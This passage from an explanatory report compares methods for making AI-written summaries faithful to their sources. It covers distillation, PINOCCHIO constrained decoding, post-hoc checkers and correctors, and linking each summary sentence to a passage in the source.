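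Elaraby and colleagues found that distillation beat training on experts' summaries for the three larger student models. For the smallest, training on GPT-5-mini's summaries worked less well than training on the experts', and training on Qwen3-14B's worked better, but not by a statistically significant margin. The paper's conclusion that distillation is consistently better therefore holds only for the larger students.

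The two largest students did worse after training on the experts' summaries than they did with a plain prompt. One of the resulting summaries was fluent and 265 words long but scored 0. Larger students sometimes described the procedure or one side's allegations and missed the court's decision. The researchers suspect that 1,000 examples are too few because expert prose differs so much from what the students would write themselves. Two models from other families also improved with Qwen3-14B's summaries and got worse with the experts'.

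The extra coverage did not always come with greater accuracy. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the share of expert-marked facts missing from the smallest student's summaries fell from 55.9% to 31.3%, but the share it got wrong rose from 10.2% to 12.2%. For the largest student, the missing share fell from 30.0% to 17.4% and the wrong share fell from 11.9% to 9.1%.

ARC starts from the experts' facts, so it would not penalise a student for also inventing a reason the court never gave. It also gives no extra weight to a fact that changes the meaning, such as a time limit. In a separate test on 87 legal summaries, ARC scores correlated with experts' ratings of coverage at 0.59 to 0.64, depending on the checking model. The results come from one collection of Canadian cases, and court opinions have an orderly structure that angry letters to a council lack.

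### Blocking words while the model writes

A developer can also intervene as the model chooses each word. King, Shen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Don't Say What You Don't Know* with PINOCCHIO, which works on top of BART, a small model by today's standards. BART builds a summary by beam search, which extends several partial summaries one word or word fragment at a time and keeps the most probable.

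The researchers first looked at why BART invents details. One BBC article about a football transfer did not give the player's first name or position. BART's summary called him a midfielder, although he was a striker. In a sample of training summaries about transfers, 88% mentioned the player's position, so the model had learned to include one and guessed a common answer.

PINOCCHIO tests each proposed word with eight simple checks. A word passes if the model assigns it a high probability, if it resembles the part of the source that the model is attending to, or if it is very common. If none of the leading candidates passes, PINOCCHIO deletes the previous word from each partial summary and tries another path. After too many failures, it produces no summary.

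Human annotators rated whether the source supported each summary:

| Result | BBC news, BART | BBC news, PINOCCHIO | Science concepts, BART | Science concepts, PINOCCHIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries produced | 282 | 211 | 268 | 207 |
| Fully consistent | 28.7% | 42.2% | 20.9% | 39.6% |
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 4.79 | 4.65 | 4.54 | 4.34 |

PINOCCHIO increased the share of fully consistent summaries by a relative 47% on news and 89% on science concepts. Most of its summaries still contained something that the source did not fully support.

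Part of the improvement came from PINOCCHIO declining difficult cases. The percentages imply that the number of fully consistent news summaries rose only from about 81 to 89, or 10%, while the number for science concepts rose from about 56 to 82, or 46%. On the full test sets, it declined 26% of the BBC articles and 60% of the science concepts. In a consultation, the council would have to list the replies the system declined to summarise.

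King and colleagues did not test PINOCCHIO on arguments, where its checks could miss small words that change a claim. It would probably accept "not" and "only" whether or not the source supports them, because these words are common. About a fifth of the errors sampled from its science summaries involved a bad paraphrase or a missing detail that changed the meaning. Its settings also failed to transfer to another summariser, PEGASUS. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which companies that offer their models only as an online service usually don't provide.

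### Checking and revising afterwards

Methods that correct a summary after it is written can be used with any model. A checker marks claims the source doesn't support, then a person or a model revises them and can repeat the check. Huang and colleagues describe these methods as effective but slower and more expensive, because every summary needs extra processing.

A 2021 corrector that used a database of extracted facts achieved little when King and colleagues examined it. It changed only about 5% of the BBC summaries. Among those changes, improvements outnumbered new errors by 15 percentage points, so there was a net gain on fewer than one summary in 100.

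Even a fairly good checker can flag more faithful sentences than unfaithful ones, because unfaithful ones are rare. Feng and colleagues used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to check 160 summaries. Their accuracy, averaged between the faithful and unfaithful groups, was 76.7%, compared with 64.2% for QAFactEval, the best of the older methods tested. Suppose a checker is right 77% of the time on both kinds of sentence, and 6% of sentences are unfaithful, the rate Ding and colleagues found for GPT-5. In 1,000 sentences, it would flag 46 of the 60 unfaithful ones and 216 of the 940 faithful ones. A model that rewrote every flagged sentence would mostly change sentences that were already correct. Newer checkers may do better, but the model revising the summary should still be free to leave a flagged sentence unchanged.

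Linking each sentence of the summary to a passage in the source lets readers make that decision. The model gives the exact words it relied on, and a simple program confirms that they occur in the source, as in Bertaglia and colleagues' analysis of EU consultation replies. A reader who follows the link from "The author wants Mill Street closed during school hours" finds "but only until the new crossing opens" in the same sentence of the letter. But the link leads to the letter's first sentence, so it doesn't show the reader the moral reason, which is in the last sentence.

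A program could help an editor find omissions by highlighting every passage of the letter that no summary sentence links to. The editor could then read only those passages. They would include the sentence about betrayal. They would also include Joan Pratt's figure, which the editor might leave out on purpose.
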